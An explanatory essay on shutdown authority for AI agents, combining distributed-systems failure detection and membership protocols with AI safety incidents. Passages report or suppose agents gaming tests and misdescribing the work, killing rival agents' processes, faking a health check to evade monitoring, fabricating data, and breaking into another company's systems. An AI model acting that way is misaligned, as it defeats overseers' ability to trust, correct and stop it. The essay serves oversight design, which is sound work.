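# Who Should Hold the Power to Shut Down an Agent in a Multi-Agent System

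## Shutdown authority and its parts

Shutdown authority in a multi-agent system is the recognised power to have one of its AI agents stopped. Distributed computing and AI safety research both bear on who should hold it. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and cooperate by sending messages, have long dealt with programs that fail, fall silent or send false information. AI safety researchers study how people can keep the ability to halt an AI system. Both fields apply to groups of agents that write code, spend money and message one another, often faster than anyone can follow.

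Suppose a company uses seven agents, A to G, to maintain the software for its online shop. The agents share a code repository, a task list and a message channel. A separate supervisor program assigns their tasks, and two engineers own the project and check on it a few times a day. G's task is to make the automated tests run faster. One morning it starts deleting failing tests, which does shorten the run time. Then it rewrites the module that records payments, which B, C and D depend on. Each time one of them restores the old version, G puts its own back. G answers every message promptly and describes the work as a clean-up. By noon the shop is losing orders. Someone should stop G, but the setup doesn't specify who has the authority to do so.

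Teams of this kind exist. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that worked on one shared codebase without active human intervention and produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. There are also reports of damage, though they tend to be disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times account of an outage at Amazon Web Services the previous December, after Amazon's own AI coding tool made changes. Amazon calls it a user error. People could easily have the same argument about G, disagreeing over whether to blame the agent or whoever gave it so much access.

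An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The report calls the software around the model the harness. It turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. To stop G, someone has to end or block the loop in G's harness. The model itself usually runs in a data centre and continues to answer requests, and A to F may well use the same model.

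In the same report, a multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. A shared file is enough, so the seven agents would qualify even without their message channel. Copies of one design count as separate agents because each has its own context, the text available to its model. Tests on single agents may be weak evidence of how such a group will behave. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that are each corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown, can be incorrigible together.

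### Suspecting, deciding and enforcing

Stopping an agent involves detecting a problem, deciding whether to shut the agent down, and enforcing that decision. Different parties can perform these three acts. For example, B notices that its tests keep vanishing and suspects G. The supervisor weighs B's complaint against G's account and decides whether to stop G. The platform that hosts the agents enforces a shutdown by withdrawing G's access or killing its process. B has the evidence but no right to order the shutdown. The supervisor has that right but may not control the machine. The platform can act at once but has no information about the quality of the payments module.

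OpenAI adopted this kind of division after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Software raises the alarm, and people decide whether to pause and make sure the pause happens, but the rule to pause when in doubt settles part of their decision in advance. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

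The agent facing shutdown can also have a say in the decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, one session can lead a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead sends a shutdown request to a teammate, which can accept it or refuse with an explanation. This gives the teammate something close to a veto over the lead, but not over the human user, who can skip the exchange and stop the teammate with a keystroke.

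An agent can also have the power to shut down another agent without the authority to do so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the case of G. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and none knew of the others at the start. Over four hours, they disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that found and killed rival processes. Outcomes varied by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Nobody had given the agents the right to stop each other, but their administrator access to the shared machine let them do it. If a company leaves the authority unassigned, the power may go to whichever agent uses such access first.

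Sometimes the gap is reversed, and people have the right to object but no means of acting on the objection. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that human reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke access to tools.

### Isolation, eviction and termination

An order to stop G can mean isolation, eviction or termination, which differ in how much can be undone later. Isolation cuts G off from work, tools or messages while keeping its state. The engineers could withdraw its permission to write to the repository, read its logs, and restore the permission an hour later, losing little more than that hour. Eviction removes G from the group's list of members, so A to F no longer accept its messages or count its votes. The group can readmit G, but by then its tasks have gone to others and its information about the project is out of date. Termination permanently ends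 G's process. The company can start a new agent from the same model and instructions, but that agent will lack whatever G had learned, unless someone saved it. None of these measures restores the deleted tests or the lost orders.

Products do not follow these terms. In Claude Code, the lead can revive a teammate that is no longer running, along with any saved conversation, by sending it a message while the session is still open. That kind of stop is closer to isolation than to termination.

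Eviction alone only removes G from a list. G's process may keep running with the same passwords and keys. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a group of agents that attacked a guarded gateway. The gateway offered them a false credential as bait and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three agents lost their access within a minute of receiving the bait. They sent 58 more requests, and the gateway refused them all. Revoking their access worked because the gateway stood between them and the resources they were trying to reach. If G were evicted but still had a working password to the payments database, no such barrier would stop it.

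Killing the process also doesn't guarantee that its actions stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the task's access token and sees the process exit. But the task had already placed a message in a queue, and a worker on another machine can still pick it up and carry out the action. G might have queued a batch of refunds this way before anyone stopped it. Ordinary software faults add to the problem. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found in each a set-up where an action still took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. The outcome could depend on obscure details, such as whether the tool ran on a separate thread.

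If G has started sub-agents, their work may also continue unseen after G stops. Reid and colleagues propose that each agent should pass a shutdown signal down to the agents it started, and that every agent should have a time limit in case the signal fails to arrive. Claude Code is stricter and bars teammates from creating teammates. However, stopping every agent below G could also do harm, because a sub-agent that G started may also be running tests for C, on C's authority. Zhu and Wang argue that such work should continue once the system has explicitly tied it to the authority that remains valid.

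Like Khan, Zhu and Wang propose putting a barrier at the resource, where an action would take effect, instead of relying on the agent's own software to stop. In distributed computing, this is called fencing. Their procedure can also return "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, so a controller that has merely stopped hearing from an agent cannot record a successful shutdown.

### Crash faults, gray failures and Byzantine faults

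How a group must respond to a bad member depends on how that member fails. In a crash fault, a member stops and does nothing more. Anthropic warns that teammates in Claude Code may stop after an error instead of recovering. If E stopped like that, the group would have an unfinished task but nothing to shut down.

A gray failure is harder to see, because the member keeps responding but does its work badly. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Checking only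 whether o3 was still responding would not have revealed the problem. The operator banned o3 from the project after months of similar inventions.

A member with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes lying and telling different peers different things. In Anthropic's experiment with the three rival agents, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to get past a peer's monitoring script by making its own Rust program answer the script's health check with "typescript", so that the script would mistake the program for the peer's work. Faults like this make the decision itself unreliable, because the group can no longer trust members' accusations or denials, and B's complaint about G might be false.

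The categories describe behaviour, not motive. They also overlap, because "arbitrary" covers silence and poor work as well as lies. G is hard to classify at noon because its talk of a clean-up could be an honest mistake about a badly done job or a cover story, and the messages would read the same either way. A design that allows only for crashes would miss G, while one that allows for Byzantine faults has to assume the worst of every member.

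### The two errors

Whoever decides about G can err by removing a healthy agent or by keeping a harmful one. In the *Optional Traps* experiment, one legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but came across the bait, chose it over its own key, and lost its access. Harmful agents can also stay because monitoring misses them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, it missed 20 of them every time and caught eight every time. Detection of the other twelve varied between runs.

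A group can remove a healthy agent or keep a harmful one, and reducing one error tends to raise the other because the two kinds of agent can look alike. Good programmers sometimes delete tests, and an agent doing a sensible clean-up may well annoy three colleagues. If one complaint is enough to remove an agent, the group will lose some healthy members, but if removal takes complaints from four agents, a harmful agent like G will stay until it has upset that many.

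A little arithmetic shows where the line should fall. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that G is harmful. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a harmful agent until the next review, and *R* the cost of removing a healthy one. Keeping G has an expected cost of *pK*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, so removal is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *K*).

If a harmful agent does nine times as much harm as the loss of a healthy one, the threshold is one in ten. Nine in ten agents right at that threshold are healthy, but removing them all is still sensible given the relative harms. The threshold also depends on the measure used. Isolation is easier to undo than termination, so *R* is smaller, and weaker evidence can justify it.

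OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and lets the user resume it if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI then tuned it to interrupt less often without, it says, weakening the safeguard. Only better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed problems. OpenAI's monitor gets that evidence by reading the whole course of a session, whereas earlier controls looked at one action at a time. An emergency may not allow for this. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, says people would have to judge when to use a kill switch, perhaps before they have all the facts.

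### The candidate holders

Suspicion can come from anywhere, and enforcement usually falls to whoever runs the machines. The dispute over shutdown authority is therefore mostly about who decides. For the seven agents there are five candidates, which a company could also combine:

- **A supervisor.** The program that hands out the tasks also decides who stops. It could be an LLM agent itself, like the lead in Claude Code.
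- **Any one peer.** B could have G stopped on its own judgement, and G could do the same to B.
- **A quorum of peers.** G goes if enough of the others vote for it, a quorum being a set of members large enough for its joint decision to bind the group.
- **The agent itself.** G stops because it concludes that it should, or because a built-in condition such as a time limit takes effect.
- **People outside the group.** The two engineers decide, or an operator at the company that hosts the agents. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, with which an operator can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. Lawmakers have taken an interest in this candidate too. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would oblige developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, though Hall found it still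 in committee in September 2026.

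## How an agent comes to be suspected of failure

The simplest reason to suspect an agent is that other agents have stopped hearing from it. Suppose E takes a task at 10:00 and B has received nothing from it by 10:10. E may have crashed, but its machine may also be overloaded, or its last message may be waiting in a queue. B can ask E whether it is still running, but if no answer comes, B still can't tell which of these happened.

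If every message were guaranteed to arrive within a second and every healthy agent to reply within two, B could conclude after five seconds without a reply that E had crashed. An asynchronous network has no limit on how long a message or a program step can take, so however long B waits, a healthy E might still reply later. Real networks are usually fast, but nobody can guarantee a maximum delay under heavy load, so researchers often assume that the network is asynchronous.

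### Why a group may never decide

The uncertainty is a bigger problem when the members have to decide something together, such as whether to remove E. Researchers call the general problem consensus. Each member starts with a value, 0 or 1 (say, keep or remove), and all working members must settle on the same one. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out a protocol that always answers 0. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one member may stop without warning. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and no member lies.

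The proof assumes that such a protocol exists and derives a contradiction. The state of the whole system consists of every member's memory and every message still in transit. The state is bivalent if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes, and univalent if only one is.

At least one starting state must be bivalent. If none were, the initial votes would always determine the outcome. If we then took votes that lead to 0 and changed them one at a time until they led to 1, some single change, say to E's vote, would have to flip the outcome. But E might crash before it sends anything, and the others would then have to decide without it. They would see the same thing whichever way E meant to vote, so they would reach the same value in both cases, which contradicts the flip.

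The system can also stay bivalent, because there is always a point at which the network can deliver a waiting message without settling the outcome. Suppose there were a message to E that settled the outcome whenever it arrived. Then at some point delivering it at once would lead to 0, and delivering it one step later would lead to 1. If B takes the step in between, the order makes no difference, because B and E act independently, so the outcomes can't differ. The step must therefore be E's own. But E might fall silent at that point, and the others would have to decide without it. If E was only slow, it can still resume and take either path, one leading to 0 and the other to 1, and one of those paths contradicts whatever the others decided.

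A run can therefore continue forever without a decision, even if no member crashes and every member gets its turn and receives its oldest waiting message. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because the protocol has to be able to continue without E, which may only be slow.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching consensus in practice. They called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing, and for weaker requirements, such as a protocol that finishes with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always works if a majority of members is running at the start and none crashes afterwards. But a vote on E's removal may never finish if it uses a deterministic protocol and assumes nothing about timing.

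### Detectors that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), got around the theorem by giving each member a failure detector, which keeps a list of the members it suspects of having crashed. The detector may list a healthy member and later remove it, and two members' lists may differ. They define detectors by their completeness and accuracy, regardless of how the list is produced, and call a member correct if it never crashes.

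- **Strong completeness:** every correct member eventually suspects every crashed member, permanently.
- **Weak completeness:** for every crashed member, at least one correct member eventually suspects it, permanently.
- **Strong accuracy:** nobody suspects a member before it crashes.
- **Weak accuracy:** there is at least one correct member that nobody ever suspects.
- **Eventual strong accuracy:** from some time on, no correct member suspects another correct member.
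- **Eventual weak accuracy:** from some time on, there is at least one correct member that no correct member suspects.

Strong and weak accuracy are perpetual, which means that they hold from the start. The eventual versions allow any number of mistakes beforehand. A detector needs both completeness and accuracy to be useful, since one that suspects everybody is complete and one that suspects nobody is accurate. Combining the properties gives eight classes:

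| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong completeness** | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually Perfect (◇P) | Eventually Strong (◇S) |
| **Weak completeness** | Q | Weak (W) | ◇Q | Eventually Weak (◇W) |

The two rows are equivalent because members can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by regularly sending each other their lists of suspects. Each recipient adds the names to its own list and removes the sender, which is evidently alive. The seven agents would spread accusations this way, but with no lasting harm, because any agent that receives a message from the accused stops suspecting it.

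The weakest class, Eventually Weak, is enough for consensus if a majority of members is correct. In a group of seven, at least four must keep running. A companion paper by Chandra and others showed that consensus needs at least this much information about failures. The detectors can keep making mistakes forever, and every member can wrongly suspect B throughout, as long as the correct members eventually stop suspecting one correct member, say D.

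The algorithm works in rounds, with members taking turns as coordinator. The coordinator collects proposals from a majority, picks the one adopted most recently and sends it to everyone. Each member either adopts it and replies to accept or, if it suspects that the coordinator has crashed, refuses and moves on. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority, and if they all accept, the value is locked. Any later coordinator must also collect proposals from a majority, and two majorities of seven always share a member, so it will receive the locked value and pick it again. A wrong suspicion may waste a round, but the group decides once D is coordinator and nobody suspects it.

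If the algorithm had to survive four crashes out of seven, its members could make contradictory decisions. Suppose a slow network cuts off A, B and C from the other four. Each side suspects that the other has crashed and has to decide alone, so one may choose 0 and the other 1. When the network recovers, everyone drops the false suspicions, which satisfies eventual accuracy, but the decisions still conflict. With the Strong class of failure detectors, in which at least one correct member is never suspected, consensus can survive six crashes out of seven.

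If the detectors never become accurate enough, the group may stall, but it will not make contradictory decisions.

### Heartbeats and thresholds

Most detectors in practice use heartbeats, short messages that a member sends at regular intervals to show that it is alive. If no heartbeat arrives from E within a set timeout, B adds E to its list of suspected members. If one arrives later, B removes E from the list and allows it a longer timeout. This may not work in a purely asynchronous network, because delays can keep outgrowing the timeout. But if delays eventually stay under some limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will grow until it exceeds that limit, and the false suspicions will stop.

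A fixed timeout suits some uses better than others, since a short one finds crashes quickly and a long one makes fewer mistakes. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. Their detector records when recent heartbeats arrived and fits a normal distribution to the intervals between them. From this it estimates *P*(*t*), the probability that a heartbeat will come more than *t* seconds after the one before. After *t* seconds of silence the level of suspicion is

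φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*).

A φ of 1 means about one heartbeat in ten comes this late, a φ of 2 one in a hundred, and a φ of 3 one in a thousand. Each application sets its own threshold for acting. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, still uses this formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, with a configurable threshold.

Suppose E's heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. E then sends about 8,640 a day, and a normal distribution gives these results:

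| Threshold φ | Silence before suspicion | False suspicions of a healthy E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 seconds | 864 a day |
| 2 | 14.7 seconds | 86 a day |
| 3 | 16.2 seconds | 9 a day |
| 5 | 18.5 seconds | one in 12 days |

Six more seconds of waiting cut the mistakes by a factor of ten thousand. But the probability that E has crashed also depends on how often agents crash, so φ alone does not give it. If E crashes once in every 100,000 heartbeats, a threshold of 3 produces about 100 false alarms for each real crash, so only about 1% of suspicions are right. That is too low to justify removing E, even for a company willing to act on a 10% chance that it has crashed. At a threshold of 5, about half the suspicions are right.

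Real delays are also less regular than a normal distribution would predict. Hayashibara and colleagues sent nearly six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, about ten a second. Neither machine failed, and only 0.4% of the heartbeats were lost, but the losses came in bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes. Judging by the lengths of the bursts, a rule to remove the sender after a minute of silence would have shut out a healthy machine three times that week. The formula also underestimated the chance of a mistake. A threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in a hundred million heartbeats, but at that level the loss of a single heartbeat could still trigger a suspicion.

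The paper's example uses three thresholds for a master program that hands out jobs to workers. When its suspicion of a worker reaches the low threshold, the master stops sending it new jobs. At the moderate threshold it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and only at the high one does it remove the worker from its list. For E, this would mean isolation on weak evidence and eviction on strong evidence.

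### Suspicions that nobody can withdraw

These detectors are useful despite their mistakes because a member can withdraw a suspicion. Chandra and Toueg require the group to treat a suspected member like any other. Even if everyone wrongly and permanently suspects E, it must still receive the same messages in the same order as the others, and they must accept what it sends. They also describe a property called repentance, which requires B's detector to drop its suspicion of E once B has proof that E was running after all, such as a reply to a message that B sent after it began to suspect E.

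Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, took the opposite approach and removed a suspected member from all its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. Applications could then rely on every crash report, because Isis had made it true. But each mistake removed a healthy member, so Isis had to detect failures more slowly, with timeouts set near the longest expected delay. At the time, these timeouts exceeded ten seconds. Chandra and Toueg could set timeouts closer to the average delay, because a mistake would only hold up the work.

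The same problem arises if a supervisor terminates any agent it suspects. Eventual accuracy means only that the mistakes stop at some unknown time. It doesn't limit how many come first, or protect an agent terminated by mistake before then. A mistaken suspicion delays the group if the supervisor can withdraw it. But if each suspicion terminates an agent, four mistakes leave three of the original seven, too few for the majority that the algorithm needs. The guarantee then no longer applies, because it assumes that most members keep running and the supervisor has terminated most of them.

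Termination also removes the evidence of the mistake. B can detect that its timeout was too short when a late heartbeat arrives from E. If E has been terminated, no heartbeat will arrive, except perhaps one already in transit, so B keeps the same timeout and the next slow agent is terminated too. The supervisor's record may look perfect, because every agent it reported as down was down by the time anyone checked. A company that wants to know how many healthy agents it is losing has to measure that separately, for example by isolating some suspects and seeing which recover.

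There is still a case for killing suspects. Leners, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (2011), point out that programs become complicated when they must allow for a suspect that is still running. If E holds the only right to write to the payments database and the group gives that right to F while E is still running, both may write at once. Certainty that E has stopped prevents this. They compared two methods for keeping copies of a service, and the one that relied on this certainty needed 21% less code and two machines instead of three.

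Leners and colleagues acknowledge that killing whatever is suspected of failure leads to needless kills when the suspicion is false. A detector can easily achieve two of three aims (speed, reliability and little disruption), but achieving all three is hard. Their system, Falcon, is designed to do so by gathering better evidence from monitors inside the application, the operating system, the layer that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. For instance, a monitor can confirm that a program is dead, without waiting, by detecting that it has vanished from the operating system's list of running processes. When the evidence is inconclusive, Falcon kills the smallest part it can, such as one program instead of the whole machine. It detected a range of crashes in under a second, while some widely used systems waited 30 or 60 seconds. But Falcon handles only crashes, and it depends on a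 clear sign that a program is dead or stuck.

When an agent is suspected of failure, a system can run further checks rather than only recording the suspicion or acting on it at once. Cluster membership protocols such as SWIM and Rapid do this before they evict a member.

### Restarting from saved state

Terminating an agent does not have to be permanent. The company can save E's state, terminate E when it goes quiet, and restart it if the suspicion was wrong. This would answer the objection if the restart were complete, because an agent that stops for ten minutes and resumes exactly where it was looks, from the outside, like one that was slow for ten minutes, and the theory already covers slow members. LLM agents are also easier to restore than many programs because much of their state is text: the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls.

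If an agent is terminated by mistake, someone has to find out. A wrongly suspected agent that is still running can correct the mistake by sending a message, but a terminated one depends on someone else to investigate. Restarting every terminated agent without investigating avoids this problem, but the restart then has to work whether or not the agent was healthy.

The saved state must also match the world. Suppose the supervisor terminated E while it was issuing a refund, and E's state was last saved just before the refund began. The restarted E has no record of the refund and may issue it again. Saving more often makes this less likely, but cannot rule it out unless the payment system recognises repeated requests. Other agents' actions can also make the saved state out of date. If F took over E's task, the restarted E may repeat F's work or overwrite it.

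Restarting an agent can produce a loop. If E's task includes a 20-minute test run and the supervisor terminates any agent that is silent for 10 minutes, each new E will start the tests and be terminated halfway through. If the supervisor only suspected E and left it running, E would finish the tests, and the supervisor would learn from its late message that the timeout was too short. To break the loop while still using restarts, the supervisor would need to extend the timeout after each one, even without proof that the last suspicion was wrong.

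Saved state therefore reduces the harm from a false termination, in some cases to almost nothing. An agent that only reads files and writes reports can restart with little loss. Isolation is safer for an agent that moves money or shares files with others, because it preserves the running process, which can still be asked what it was doing.

### What silence means for an LLM agent

LLM agents go silent for long periods during normal work. An agent may wait 40 minutes for a test suite, or reason at length before it writes anything that others can see. Both look like a crash to a peer that watches for messages. The intervals between messages also vary far too much for a detector that learns from recent ones. If F's last steps took 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its next step is a ten-minute test run, φ climbs above 700 before the tests finish. Any practical threshold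 would mark F as dead while it is working normally.

The harness, the software around the model, could send regular heartbeats while the agent works. That would end most of these false suspicions, but the heartbeats would show only that the harness is running. They could continue while a request to the model hangs or the agent keeps repeating a failed command, so the detector would gain accuracy but lose completeness. Falcon has the same limit. Leners and colleagues write that only the monitor inside the application can observe that the application is working. Someone also has to tell that monitor what counts as activity, which may be receiving requests for a web server, or finishing a small stage of a calculation for a numerical program.

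For an LLM agent, the harness could check whether text is still arriving from the model and whether the process behind a tool call still exists. It could also set a separate time limit for each kind of call, such as an hour for the full tests and a minute for a file search. These limits could be much shorter than a single timeout for everything because the harness, like Falcon's monitors, would be waiting for a specific event. These checks would still miss an agent that keeps producing text and finishing calls without making progress. The signals are also only as trustworthy as the software that sends them. Falcon does not cover components that send false signals, and an agent with enough access to its own machine might forge a heartbeat, much as one of Anthropic's rival agents planned to fake the answer to a health check.

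If all seven agents use the same model provider and it has an outage, they stop making progress together, and the correct majority that consensus depends on is gone. A supervisor that treated each silence as a separate crash could terminate the whole group without fixing the outage.

G would pass all of these checks. Its harness is running, its tool calls finish on time, and it answers messages faster than F does during a test run. A detector based on silence would suspect F and clear G, and only a detector that evaluates output could suspect G.

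## False eviction and how cluster membership protocols limit it

A false eviction is the removal of an agent that was working properly. Even an accurate check can cause many false evictions, because nearly all the agents it checks are healthy.

Suppose the company now runs 100 agents, checks each one every minute, and evicts any agent that fails a check. A healthy agent fails a check by mistake one time in 10,000. The company makes 144,000 checks a day, so it evicts about 14.4 healthy agents a day. If each agent really fails about once a month, that adds about 3.3 correct evictions a day, so about 81% of all evictions are wrong.

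That percentage doesn't depend on the number of agents. If *a* is the chance of a false alarm at each check and *r* is the chance that the agent has really failed since the last one, the share of evictions that are wrong is *a* / (*a* + *r*). With a check every minute, one failure a month is one in 43,200 checks, so even if the false alarm rate were also one in 43,200, half the evictions would be wrong. Checking more often raises that share unless each check also becomes more accurate. With a check every ten seconds, the company would evict 86 healthy agents a day, and 96% of its evictions would be wrong.

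An agent that fails a check has a 19% chance of having really failed. That is enough to justify removing it if a harmful agent does nine times as much damage as the loss of a healthy one. This ratio suits an agent like G, which does more damage the longer it stays, but a crashed agent mostly causes delay, so the company can spend a few more seconds checking before removing it. Membership protocols, which keep the list of programs that belong to a group, use that time in several ways.

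### A second route and a chance to reply

Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, designed a protocol in which a member looks for a second opinion before it accuses another, and the accused can reply before the group removes it. Earlier protocols often had every member send heartbeats to all the others, which for 100 agents means 9,900 messages a round. In SWIM, each member checks only one other member per round, called a protocol period, so its expected workload stays the same as the group grows. A check on E by B would go as follows:

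1. B sends E a short message, a ping, and waits for a reply.
2. If none arrives in time, B picks *k* other members at random, say C and D, and asks them to ping E and pass on any reply. This helps when only the connection between B and E is bad.
3. If B has still heard nothing by the end of the period, it marks E as suspected. Members spread the news by attaching it to the pings and replies they are sending anyway.
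4. E remains a member for a set time, and the others keep pinging it. If E learns of the suspicion, it spreads a message that it is alive.
5. If the time runs out at any member before such a message arrives, that member removes E and announces the failure. Everyone who receives the announcement removes E too.

These messages can arrive out of order, so an old denial might cancel a new accusation. To prevent this, every message about E carries E's incarnation number, which starts at 0 and which only E can raise. An accusation overrides a denial with the same number or a lower one, while a denial needs a higher number to override an accusation. If B accuses E at number 0, E answers with number 1, and F can still accuse E later at number 1. An announcement that E has failed overrides both accusations and denials. *swim for implementers* (2022) condenses these rules into a few lines of code,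 in which nothing can override a "failed" message.

Das and colleagues also let any member that gets a reply from E tell the others that E is alive. But *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) points out that this doesn't work in practice, because refuting the accusation requires raising E's number, which only E can do.

Das and colleagues give formulas for the speed and accuracy of the checks, before any suspicion period. Let *T* be the length of a protocol period, *w* the share of members that are working, and *d* the probability that a message arrives in time. In a large group, the expected time until some member detects a crash is at most

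*T* / (1 − *e*⁻ʷ).

If nearly everyone is working, this is about 1.6 periods, whatever the size of the group. The probability that a check wrongly finds a given healthy member to have failed in one period is

*w* (1 − *d*²) (1 − *wd*⁴)ᵏ / (1 − *e*⁻ʷ).

The direct check needs two messages, the ping and the reply, so it fails with probability 1 − *d*². A check through a helper needs a working helper and four messages. All *k* of these must fail as well, which is why the second bracket has the power *k*. With nearly all members working, the formula gives these chances of a mistake:

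| Messages lost or late | No helpers | One helper | Three helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 520,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 82 |

Helpers are very effective on a good network but much less effective on a bad one. The formula also assumes that each message is lost independently, whereas real losses often come in bursts. If E's own connection fails for ten seconds, all the helpers fail together.

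Das and colleagues tested the suspicion period by having 17 processes join a group one after another while the network dropped 10% of all messages. They used one helper, so the formula predicts a mistake about one time in ten. Without the suspicion period, the group shrank to two members in the basic version and four in a version that spread news on the pings. With it, the group settled at 12. The suspicion period therefore prevented most of the false evictions, but the group still could not keep all its healthy members at that level of message loss.

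If members choose whom to check at random, they might all fail to pick a crashed member for a long time. Each SWIM member therefore works through a shuffled list of the others and reshuffles it at the end. In a group of seven, B would check E at least once every 11 periods.

### When the accuser is at fault

SWIM came into wide use. Dadgar and colleagues work at HashiCorp, whose tools include a version of it, and know of groups with more than 6,000 members. But HashiCorp's customers saw healthy machines evicted, readmitted and evicted again, often when a few other machines were overloaded. An overloaded machine may receive E's reply but take too long to process it, and so accuse E. The suspicion period doesn't help if the machine is also too slow to process E's denial.

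Dadgar and colleagues reproduced the problem with 100 virtual machines, some of which they overloaded with calculations for five minutes. One overloaded machine was enough to cause false reports of failure. When four were overloaded, healthy machines wrongly reported hundreds of times that other healthy machines had failed, because reports from the overloaded machines had spread to them.

Lifeguard, a set of extensions to SWIM, makes a member wait longer for replies when the member itself shows signs of being slow. Each member keeps a score from 0 to 8. The score rises by one when a check fails, when the member has to correct a report that it may have failed, or when a helper asked to check another member sends nothing back, not even a message that it got no answer. The score falls by one after a successful check. The member multiplies its normal waiting time of half a second by the score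 plus one, so it waits up to 4.5 seconds when it is probably the slow one.

Lifeguard also makes a lone accuser wait longer before it declares a failure. The waiting time starts at a maximum and falls to a minimum as other members report the same suspicion independently. After *c* such reports it is

maximum − (maximum − minimum) × log(*c* + 1) / log 4,

until it reaches the minimum at three reports. In a group of 100, the most cautious settings that Dadgar and colleagues tested give a maximum of 60 seconds and a minimum of 10. B would wait 60 seconds if nobody else suspected E, 35 after one other report, 20 after two and 10 after three. If B receives no other reports, its accusation may be wrong, or B may be too slow to process them. A longer wait makes sense in both cases.

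The third extension requires any member that pings E while suspecting it to include the suspicion in the ping, so that E finds out early. In ordinary SWIM, other updates could take the suspicion's place in the ping.

To measure the effect, Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 members on one machine and repeatedly paused message handling at up to 32 of them. They counted every report that an unpaused member had failed:

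| | False reports | False reports made by healthy members |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| SWIM with longer waits for lone accusers | 10,174 | 89 |
| All of Lifeguard | 5,193 | 25 |

More than 99% of the false reports under SWIM came from members that were being paused. Lifeguard removed about 98% of false reports. The typical time to detect a real failure stayed close to 12.4 seconds, though the slowest 1% of detections took about a second longer. If the same fifty-fold reduction applied to the 100 agents, the company would lose one healthy agent every three or four days, and about 8% of its evictions would be wrong.

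With shorter timeouts, Lifeguard detected failures in a little over half the time SWIM took and still cut false reports by healthy members by about two-thirds. The total number of false reports, however, was almost the same as under SWIM. Which figure matters to a company that also wants faster detection depends on how its system handles the reports. A false report by a slow member does little harm if nobody acts on it, but the total matters more if any one member's report is enough for an eviction.

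### Several observers and one decision

Members sometimes disagree about whether E has failed even when none of them is slow. If a firewall blocks messages between B and E but not between C and E, B will keep accusing E, and E will keep refuting the accusation. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for such cases.

In Rapid, each member has a fixed set of observers, ten in the experiments, and an observer that can't reach it sends everyone an alert. Fewer than three alerts about a member count as noise, three to eight are inconclusive, and nine or more count as firm evidence. A member proposes a removal only when it has firm evidence against at least one member and inconclusive evidence against none. It then proposes removing everyone with nine or more alerts at once. If more than three-quarters of the group make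 the identical proposal, it takes effect. Otherwise the group falls back on a slower procedure that needs a majority.

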